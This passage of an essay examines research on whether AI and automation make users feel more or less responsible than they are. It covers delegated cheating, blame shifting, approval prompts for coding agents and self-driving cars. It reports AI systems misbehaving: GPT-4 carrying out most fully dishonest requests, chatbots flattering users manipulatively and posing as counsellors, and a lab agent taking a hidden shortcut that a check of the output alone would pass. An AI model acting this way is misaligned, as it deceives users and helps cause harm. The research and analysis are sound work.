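| Time from key press to voice | Seemed shorter | Seemed shorter |
| Time from voice to movement | Did not seem shorter | Did not seem shorter |
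| Rating of having caused the movement | Mostly high | Mostly low |

The average error was −42 milliseconds for the first interval and +31 milliseconds for the second, and the second error was not significantly different from zero. Participants therefore showed a feeling of agency over the computer's announcement but not over the ghost's movement, even when their own key press had determined the ghost's direction. Their considered judgement was much more accurate. They said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen.

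When the computer chose, participants gave low ratings whether they won or lost points, so a wish to take credit for success does not explain the ratings. The experiment could not show whether people would also take responsibility for a bad outcome they had chosen, because they hardly ever chose one.

The conclusion that the immediate feeling was absent is less certain than the finding that the intervals differed. Before testing the errors, Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of an interval's length on people's estimates. The errors left after an ordinary regression average zero across all trials, so if they are below zero for one interval, they must be above zero for another, and zero no longer marks a correct estimate. In the first experiment, at least, the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern. The last interval also began with the computer's voice, so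 participants never estimated the time between their own action and the final outcome.

Didion and colleagues also caution that a result from moving a ghost for points may not apply to remote surgery or military command. If it does, users who give a computer an exact order may have to stop and think before they recognise the outcome as their own doing, and a fast interface may not give them time to do so.

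The immediate feeling and the considered judgement can also move in opposite directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult situations, but the responsibility they explicitly reported was lower when they worked with either of two AI systems. An interface designer who looked only at binding could miss this loss. (The loss is not universal: in some teams that include an AI, people report feeling more responsible.)

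### Vague instructions

Users can also leave the exact outcome unspecified. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that people who give AI agents vague instructions delegate considerable authority over how the agents carry out the task, and often struggle to notice when the agents depart from their expectations. Vagueness may also be convenient, because a manager who tells an agent to "get the costs down" can avoid explicitly telling it to refuse valid claims.

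Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. They could therefore earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways:

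| How the participant reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Report a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Pick example data from a dishonest player | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

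In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same as in the first experiment. Changing the labels on the dial did not alter the pattern either, so the wording "maximize profit" did not cause the dishonesty.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest, which is easier to avoid when an interface lets them cheat without describing the dishonest act. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because writing a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6" is as explicit as lying in person. Yet honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. Having a machine submit the false report seems to have made a difference by itself.

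Being vague did not make the participants any less responsible. The machine couldn't change the die rolls, so it could increase the profit only by misreporting them, and anyone who thought about the dial for a few seconds could have worked this out. Ignorance of what the machine would do was therefore a poor excuse, much like John's ignorance of what the button did when he hadn't bothered to read the warning sign. Outside the experiment, it is often less clear that an instruction calls for dishonesty. A shop can increase its profits honestly, so an owner who asks an AI system to increase them may not foresee that it will fix prices with a competitor. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis counts users among those responsible, especially when they knowingly or subtly encourage unethical behaviour.

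Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about moral emotions but could not find a clear interpretation of the answers. Cheating may have increased because people felt less responsible, or because they felt just as responsible but thought they would look less dishonest to others. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a separate experiment that did measure responsibility. People who had money to share with a recipient could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. These results fit the idea that people use AI to offload responsibility, but the correlation could also arise if people used the AI first and blamed it afterwards.

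People asked for less cheating when they wrote instructions in ordinary language than when they used the dial. In the die-roll task, 390 people wrote free-form instructions, and by their own description about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have been reluctant to admit what they had asked for. Writers could be vague in the text box, but they could also state exactly what they wanted, which the dial did not allow.

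There was no clear sign in the die-roll task that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other humans to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people intended a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human to declare 85%. Machines and humans differed more in how often they complied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents carried out 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, carried out 93%. An employee's conscience may lead them to refuse a dishonest order, but when a machine is obedient, the person giving the order is often the last one who could prevent the harm, which is a reason for that person to feel more responsible.

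### Machines that look like agents

Cummings suggested that people may also shift responsibility to a computer because they see it as an agent. Pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about the automation in their cockpits. People are most likely to see a system this way when it does a lot on its own and gives little feedback. She cites interviews in which 29 computer science students, though experienced with computers, tended to hold them at least partly responsible for errors.

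The label "AI" may be enough to make users feel less responsible than they are. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people written stories about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the system were on a scale from −100 to 100.

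When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the system was active than if it was inactive, and the system 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver far more responsible than the system. When the car avoided a crash, the active system's rating rose by 137 points, and participants gave it about as much credit as the driver. It made no difference whether the system spoke or vibrated the steering wheel, so a human-sounding voice was not the cause. Participants also said the system was merely a tool.

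Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash stories with an ordinary warning system instead of an AI. They found no significant effect on the driver's rating and concluded that only AI leads people to share out the responsibility. People did rate the two devices very differently, since being active raised the AI's rating by 47 points but lowered the ordinary system's by 14. The evidence for a difference is much weaker for the driver, whose rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary system, compared with 28 with the AI. The ordinary-system sample was smaller and so less able to detect a difference, and finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not show that the two effects differ.

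Longin and colleagues note that a warning may make a driver *more* responsible, because a driver with more information has less excuse. People who rate a warned driver as less responsible may therefore be mistaken. But they are judging someone else in a story, so the experiment does not show how responsible the driver would feel.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) also reports on judgements of other people. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare that seemed racially biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI had provided input, but no less responsible than if a human adviser had. In these cases, having any adviser seems to have been enough to spread the blame. Observers can also be harsher, like the managers at the cheese factory who blamed an operator for obeying a false alert.

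*Responsible Automation* had 57 people clean a room for imaginary guests. Thirty used an ordinary vacuum cleaner for ten minutes. The other 27 used a robot, which they could set up with an app but not interfere with while it was running. Everyone then rated statements such as "I had the feeling to be responsible for the cleaning result" from 1 to 7.

*Responsible Automation* (2024) found that the robot's users felt much less responsible than people who vacuumed by hand. The reported test statistic ($t = 11.97$) implies a difference of about 3.2 standard deviations, which is extremely large for a psychological experiment. The paper gives the effect size as 0.94, but that does not fit the statistic. Both groups thought that about 84% of the dirt was gone, so the robot's users did not feel less responsible because they thought the result was worse. People who vacuumed by hand felt more responsible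 when they thought the room was cleaner, but there was no such connection among the robot's users.

A statistical analysis linked part of the difference to two perceptions. The robot's users felt less competent, and they were more likely to agree that the machine "goes its own way". Since participants rated all of this in the same questionnaire, it is hard to tell whether these perceptions caused the weaker sense of responsibility or merely accompanied it. The second perception was also accurate, because a robot vacuum cleaner does work on its own. One user said that after sending it off, "I don't have much impact anymore", which was true under the rules of the experiment.

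Later surveys suggest that this drop in felt responsibility also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Data to: Responsible Automation*, Moosheimer and Diefenbach (2026) surveyed 142 people about vacuuming and 127 about parking a car. In both surveys, automation was associated with feeling less responsible for the result. The proposed explanation, based on competence and the machine's apparent agency, held for parking but not for vacuuming.

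At home, unlike in the laboratory, the owner of a robot vacuum can move a cable out of its way, send it back to a corner it missed, or sweep the floor themselves. Owners who feel less responsible for the vacuuming itself are probably right. But if that feeling leads them never to check the floor, they feel less responsible than they are.

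## Which design features make users feel more responsible than they are?

A design feature makes users feel more responsible than they are if it strengthens their sense of responsibility without giving them the control or knowledge to match. Suppose the insurer adds a box labelled "I have reviewed this claim", which the assessor must tick before refusing a claim. The assessor still has the same time per claim and the same summary on the screen. If the box makes the assessor feel more answerable for errors in files there was no time to read, the extra feeling is a mistake. (The box does create one real responsibility, which is not to tick it falsely.)

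### Operators who absorb the blame

Blame from other people may be one reason users feel more responsible than they are. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how journalists and officials blame operators for the failures of automated systems that the operators could barely control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

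One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor, which shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

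Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission called for better-designed controls but also said the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators' decision helped cause the meltdown, but they made it because their instruments misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe. Elish points out that "human error" generally means an error by the operator, not by the people who designed the system.

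Misleading feedback can also make a correct action look like a mistake. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning would have thought he was making things worse.

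Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. The *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in a headline, and many of the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and that the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island, the automated system worked as designed but the design was at fault, which is harder for outsiders to see.

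Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shift of blame in an experiment with 199 mock jurors. Participants read about harms involving generative AI, such as an AI system deleting a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

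In 97 verdicts, participants at first assigned some of the fault to the AI. When the AI was removed, in 71 of these, some of its share went to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the company. Removing one party and keeping the others in proportion raises everyone's percentage, which explains part of this shift. But in 26 verdicts, the victim or the user gained more than this would produce. One participant had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

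These jurors were judging other people, and Elish studied news coverage and official reports, so neither study shows that operators or users blame themselves. Elish mentions the possibility only in passing, when she suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Among the Horizon postmasters, Skirrow accepted such blame and Butoy rejected it, so blame from others is weak evidence that someone feels responsible.

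### Two buttons and no way out

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, varied how much choice people had and asked them directly how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble in each one, for example because of bad weather. The video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

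When there was a correct action, the AI never greyed it out. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated statements about the crash on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could choose from two, four or six. The feeling did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six options, so a second option raised it to about the same level as six did. People with one option also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it.

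These people do not seem to have assigned the responsibility they did not feel to the developer, whose responsibility rating did not differ significantly between the groups. The results for the AI are less clear. The paper's summary reports no change in how responsible people thought the AI was, but one of the paper's tests found a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

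Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer a *pseudo-choice*, one that cannot improve the outcome. In their view, participants felt responsible only when their choice was meaningful.

The last video casts doubt on that. No action could save the drone, so a person with six buttons had no more power to prevent the crash than a person with one. Yet people with several buttons felt more responsible. If their ratings were about this crash, the extra buttons made them feel responsible for something they could not have prevented.

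Participants rated the key statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", after all ten videos, so it is uncertain which crash they had in mind. People with two or more options had made more mistakes in the first nine videos, when a correct action was available. Some of them had crashed drones they could have saved, and their higher ratings may be a fair judgement of those errors. They may also have learned from those videos that a crash meant a bad choice, and wrongly applied that lesson to the tenth.

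The statement's wording is also ambiguous. Faas and colleagues treat it as a measure of moral responsibility, but a participant could agree with it and mean only "the drone crashed after I pressed the button". Their questionnaire asked separately about causing the crash, deserving blame and deserving punishment, and participants might have meant any of these by "responsible". A better experiment would give every group the same record of successes, ask only about the final crash, and tell half the participants beforehand that nothing could have prevented it. If the extra buttons had no effect in that half, the feeling of responsibility would depend on a false belief that a better choice existed.

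The experiment suggests a limit to what pseudo-choices can do. Participants offered only one action could also reject it, so they always had two possible responses. But rejecting everything did not solve the drone's problem, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Despite having this useless alternative, those offered one action felt less responsible than those offered two that looked real. A pseudo-choice may therefore make users feel more responsible only if they mistake it for a real choice. An assessor who could click either "Refuse" or "Refuse and close file" would probably notice at once that the choice was not real. A choice between two plausible reasons for refusing the claim might be both more effective and more deceptive.

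The experiment also showed a conflict between performance and felt responsibility. Participants made better decisions when they had only one option, but not detectably better ones when they had two options instead of six. An operator of real drones that wanted the fewest crashes would therefore have to give its overseers no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such a case.

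### A teammate that cannot take its share

Working beside an AI may make people take more of the responsibility, even without any buttons. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank, in which a person worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not identify which member had caused it.

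Participants divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100. At 0, it all belonged to the teammate, and at 100, it all belonged to the participant or to the employee in the story. In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the human who worked with an AI:

| Study | Person judged | Mistake | Score beside an AI | Score beside a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
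| 2 | Another employee | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans that customers could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Another employee | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |

(For the falsified information, the paper also gives a score of 65.6 beside an AI, but its test statistics fit 64.6.)

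Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, since the stories gave no reason to blame one member more. By that standard, the AI did not always make people's views of themselves less accurate, because participants who imagined a human teammate consistently gave themselves less than half. In the first study, the AI moved the average closer to an even split, from 9.2 points below it to 2.2 points below. In the third, it moved the average further away, from 1.5 points below to 8.9 above. In the fourth, the average was about as far above an even split with the AI as it was below without it.

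Individual scores varied widely around these averages. In the first study, they had a standard deviation of 33 points beside an AI and 24 beside a human. With a spread of 33 on a 100-point slider, many people must have taken far more than half the responsibility and many others far less, so an average of 48 does not mean that the typical participant was nearly right.

The even split is also a questionable standard. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, an AI teammate should receive no moral responsibility. That doesn't mean the human deserves 100, because the mistake may have been the fault of a manager, the software's developer, or nobody, and the slider didn't offer those options. A participant who thought that the AI couldn't be to blame and that whoever bought it was could only move the slider towards themselves, leave it in the middle, or move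 it towards the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as a constrained system that follows instructions, and its human teammate as the one who can question or overrule it. In the second study, participants also rated which team member was more autonomous, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of difference. The researchers tested two other explanations. Participants did not feel that an AI teammate threatened their self-worth significantly more than a human one did. They thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

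If this explanation is right, participants knew that a human can usually overrule a machine and wrongly assumed that the person in the story could too. They were not told whether this person had the time, information or permission to do so. The assumption fails for the insurance assessor, who has the permission but not the time. An employer could correct it by telling staff which decisions they can influence. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend documenting who decides what, and warn that telling employees to "own the outcome" of AI-assisted work may reinforce a sense of responsibility they already have.

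The studies are limited because all the scenarios were imaginary and set in a bank, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Rating responsibility on a slider is also not the same as feeling responsible for a real mistake.

### "You're always in control"

AI agents, which use software to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, can come with assurances that the user is in control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product announcement, tells users that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. The release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), repeat that the agent works while "keeping you in control". Someone who believes this is likely to see a failure as their own, since a person who was always in control could have prevented it.

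*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 Data & Society report by Passi and Singh, argues that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and can direct its behaviour. A pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the agents they studied, developers had mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected to help users understand the agents or see what they were doing, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh conclude that users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

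Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory also shows why users who are warned to check an AI system's output may be checking the wrong thing. Researchers there had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the range that the researchers accepted. A user who checked just the output would have approved it. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

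Reading through an AI system's steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. A user who trusted a wrong answer without reading the messages would have been a little careless at most, but a warning to check the output would make the error seem entirely the user's fault.

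Some evidence suggests that people accept this way of assigning responsibility. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about manipulative replies from chatbots. In one scenario, a chatbot gave a user unfounded praise, and six participants held the user responsible for being taken in. One complained that users "blindly trust" the system. But only half of the 34 had noticed that the flattery was manipulative, so these six expected more vigilance than many people could manage. Another participant said that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". When a chatbot pretended to be a licensed counsellor, by contrast, 22 participants blamed the company and only two blamed the user. As with the Therac-25, users seem to have escaped blame because the product's fault was flagrant.

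### What people catch when they approve

A prompt that asks for approval before each action gives users more control than a slogan or a disclaimer does, because they can say no. But they may not be able to use that control well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

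In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify replacing approval prompts with the automated check as the default setting. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. But real users see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and the testers became less careful as the prompts added up.

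It is not obvious how responsible a user should feel after approving a dangerous command. The prompt's text showed the danger, and the user could have read it. This makes the user more like John, who ignored the warning sign above the button, than like the assessor, who had no time to open the file. But when about 95% of people miss a danger after 50 prompts, the procedure demands more attention than people normally sustain. Unlike an individual user, the company that designed the procedure can measure that failure rate. The user therefore bears some responsibility for not reading, but is wrong to think "anyone else would have caught it". A developer who knows the figures and keeps relying on such prompts bears more responsibility.

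Anthropic measured what people caught, not how responsible they felt. The drone experiment gives a reason to doubt that clicking "Approve" makes people feel responsible. People in that experiment felt least responsible when they could select only one action, and a prompt to accept or reject a single proposed action closely resembles that condition. An approval prompt may still make people feel more responsible than no prompt would, but it may do so less than a choice between two plausible plans would, even if the person knows too little to choose well between them.

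The same data support using some prompts. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently exercise judgement when they are asked infrequently and about something they understand, such as what they want done. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who leaves routine coding to the automated check but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

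Passi and Singh also argue that agents need deliberate stopping points where a user can inspect or redirect the work before a small error becomes a serious one. They say the hard part is deciding where to put them. A well-placed prompt can correct the opposite mistake, when users feel less responsible than they are. If a user gives an agent a vague instruction and then sees the prompt "Delete 4,000 customer records?", they learn what the agent is about to do. That knowledge makes them more responsible for the result, so they are right to feel more responsible. Repeated requests to run harmless commands don't give the user this kind of information.

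Users can also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Those users can't excuse themselves by saying they never saw a command, because they chose not to see it. When the company makes automated checking the default, that choice is largely the company's, and users would be right to feel less responsible for individual commands. They would still be responsible for the task they set and for judging whether an agent should do it.

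### Why the findings conflict

Some experiments find that AI makes people feel, or seem, less responsible, and others find the opposite. Their designs differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Task | Was it clear who did what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Using a robot or cleaning by hand | Real | Yes | Less responsibility with the robot |
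| Driver with an AI warning system | Active or inactive AI | Imagined | Mostly | Less responsibility for the driver when the AI was active |
| Faas and colleagues | One option or several, with an AI in every group | Simulated | Yes, with one option | Less responsibility with one option |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An AI teammate or a human one | Imagined | No | More responsibility with the AI |

Whether AI seems to raise or lower users' sense of responsibility depends partly on what it is compared with. Suppose an assessor would rate their own responsibility for a wrong refusal at 90 out of 100 when working alone, 60 when working with an AI and 45 when working with a human colleague. Compared with working alone, using the AI would lower the assessor's sense of responsibility by 30 points, but compared with working with a colleague, it would raise it by 15. Both findings would be correct,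 because an AI takes over some of the work but people find it less convincing to share blame with an AI than with a colleague.

Earlier research fits this pattern. In the stories about biased decisions in courts and hiring, advice from an AI reduced the decision-maker's responsibility compared with having no adviser, but not compared with having a human one. Nguyen and colleagues note a similar conflict in research on driving. One group found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made errors, while another found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

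The response format also affects how responsible people appear to feel. The robot's users rated their own responsibility on a separate scale, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues had participants use a slider to divide a fixed total between themselves and their teammate. Suppose someone always feels responsible to degree 3, and thinks a human teammate is responsible to degree 4 but an AI only to degree 2. If asked to split 100 points, they would give themselves 3/7 of the points (43) when working with the human and 3/5 (60) when working with the AI. Their score would be 17 points higher with the AI, even though they feel equally responsible in both cases. The slider results may therefore show only that people hold an AI less responsible than a human teammate, not that they feel more responsible themselves.

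People who perform a task also have evidence that readers of a story lack. Someone who has just watched a robot clean a room knows how little they did, and someone with a single button knows they had no choice. Readers of the bank stories had no memory of doing anything, so they had to rely on general ideas about who is in charge at work. But the use of imagined stories can't be the whole explanation, since the study of drivers also used them and found the opposite effect.

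Ambiguity may explain that difference. The driver's story described one car, one warning system and one crash, and readers could see that the system had taken part in the driver's task. In the bank, nobody knew which member of the team had made the mistake. When it is unclear who did what, people may assume that humans supervise machines and so attribute the unexplained part to the human. If so, a clear record of what the AI and the person each did should weaken the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest varying related cues, such as an "approval required" policy, in future experiments.

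These comparisons don't by themselves show whether a feeling of responsibility is accurate. Suppose one insurer gives an AI system to assessors who used to work alone, while another uses the same system to replace one member of each two-person team. With the figures above, felt responsibility would fall from 90 to 60 at the first company and rise from 45 to 60 at the second. Assessors at both companies would then have the same job and feel equally responsible. Whether 60 was too high would depend on how many of the files they had time to read.

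## What do automated cars teach their drivers about responsibility?

Carmakers have tried more directly than most designers to tell users their responsibilities, through manuals, advertisements, dashboard icons and alarms. But drivers also draw conclusions from how a car behaves, and a car that steers itself well for an hour gives the impression that it can drive without them.

Engineers sort cars into six levels of automation defined by the standards body SAE International, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels above 0 amount to three arrangements:

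| Arrangement | SAE level | Who drives | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car assists | 1 and 2 | The person, with help in steering, controlling speed or both | Watch the road and the system constantly, and correct mistakes |
| The car drives itself but may hand back control | 3 | The car, in suitable conditions | Be ready to take over when an alert sounds |
| The car needs no driver | 4 (in limited conditions) and 5 (everywhere) | The car | Nothing, while the system is driving |

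The levels divide up tasks but do not settle who is to blame for a crash.

### A test drive with a hidden driver

In June 2019, Volvo Cars had 20 people drive a modified car around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic. The car had a level 2 mode and a mode that the researchers called level 4, which worked only in dense traffic. In the second mode, the steering wheel locked and apps such as YouTube appeared on the central screen. A test driver steered from the back seat with concealed controls, so the car seemed to drive itself. Before setting off, the participants received written and spoken explanations of their responsibility in each mode.

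Two publications analyse the interviews held after the drive. Erhardsson and Lidander (2020), in *Who’s in charge?*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, worked with Volvo. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who’s in charge?*, a journal article with the same title, report on the same drives. The thesis counts the answers as follows:

| Mode | Felt responsible | Felt somewhat responsible | Felt the system was responsible |
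|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (17 people) | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 4 (18 people) | 10 | 3 | 5 |

By the researchers' standard, drivers should have felt responsible at level 2, when the car was assisting them, and not at level 4, when it was driving. Drivers more often felt wrongly responsible at level 4 than felt too little responsibility at level 2. Five people correctly held the system responsible at level 4, but only two of them also clearly held themselves responsible at level 2. Many drivers seem to have had the same attitude in both modes, despite the explanations.

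The standard is a little harsh, though. When traffic thinned out in the level 4 mode, an alert sounded and the driver had up to a minute to take over, so a driver who felt responsible for staying awake and within reach of the wheel was right. The interviewers asked questions such as "Do you feel responsible at all times?", and a truthful yes from such a driver could have counted as an error.

When participants explained why they felt responsible at level 4, ten mentioned sitting in the driver's seat and four mentioned being able to switch the system on or off. The off switch is a weak reason under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, because drivers whom the designers have invited to watch YouTube cannot be expected to know when to press it. At level 2, nine participants mentioned steering and monitoring. Only two mentioned the hands-on-wheel icon, which was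 meant to remind them of their role.

Erhardsson and Lidander combined these reasons into a model. Feeling responsible motivates drivers to take control, and having control makes them feel responsible. Trust, experience, expectations, and information from the car and the road affect both. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that the system can handle heavy rain may think it has more control than it does, feel less responsible for steering, and start looking at a phone. The model is based on participants' own explanations, which may not be the real causes, and some participants could not say why they felt responsible.

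### Two symbols that were not enough

Erhardsson and Lidander also designed two sets of dashboard symbols. One set showed who was responsible by placing the word "driver" under a symbol. It looked the same at levels 0 and 2, because the human is responsible at both. The other set used rings around symbols for the person and the car to show how control was divided, and had a different version for each level.

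In an online survey, 101 people matched the symbols to statements such as "I can lay back and relax". In the first set, the word "driver" confused many people when it referred to the car. In the second set, many thought the level 4 symbol meant they could let go of the wheel, but only 9% thought it meant they could relax. The level 2 symbol was also unclear. One person understood that the car did part of the driving but asked which part.

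The students continued with the second set because the first did not distinguish assisted driving from ordinary driving. The first set was accurate about responsibility, though, since a level 2 driver is as responsible as the driver of an ordinary car. The second set showed that the driver's work had changed, but a picture of shared control can easily suggest shared responsibility.

They then interviewed ten regular users of level 2 systems, eight of whom drove Volvos. About half understood that the level 2 symbol meant the car was helping them. All ten thought the level 4 symbol showed an autonomous car that the driver should still assist in some way. They did not expect the symbols to greatly affect how responsible they felt. The thesis concludes that a symbol alone is not enough, partly because people wanted to know what they had to do. The pandemic prevented a road test, so it remains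 unknown how well the symbols would offset the impression made by a car that steers itself.

These regular users felt almost fully responsible at level 2, as they should. Yet they often saw the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel as advice they could dismiss, because they felt responsible for the driving. They also felt little responsibility for having the knowledge and skill to use the system. A carmaker that measured only how responsible they felt would have missed both problems.

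The thesis ends with a checklist for developers. The first questions cover where the system will be used, what conditions it needs, whether the driver is legally responsible, and how the driver should behave. The rest are yes-or-no questions about each part of the model, such as whether the information about the driver's role is clear, whether the feel of the steering wheel could contradict it, and whether the developers have considered that drivers may trust the system too much after a long period without problems. A "no" is a reason to reconsider the design and doesn't mean it has failed. The checklist could catch obvious contradictions early, but many of its questions are only about whether the developers have considered something, so a team could answer "yes" throughout without observing a driver.

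### Accepting responsibility without being ready to act

Drivers may accept responsibility and still be unprepared to take over. In *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, Titah (2024), an information technology researcher at HEC Montréal, describes a team's research in progress, including two studies of what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, the more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to maintain the awareness they would need to take over. Respondents generally accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control if something went wrong.

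Titah suggests that many users may therefore feel encouraged to shun their responsibility to intervene, but the result doesn't show this, because a sense of agency is not a sense of responsibility. A driver might intend to grab the wheel out of fear, or because the law requires it, without feeling that they had caused the car's movements. The finding does suggest that strengthening drivers' sense of agency may not be enough to make them intervene. The finding also concerns intentions rather than actions, and a driver who intends to take over may still notice the danger too late.

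George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured people's actual reactions by having 24 participants overtake traffic in a virtual reality driving simulator. In every automated drive, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver. The researchers had told participants to intervene when the system behaved unsafely.

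The researchers compared two ways of steering. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In *traded control*, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. After each drive, participants rated how responsible and how much in control they felt.

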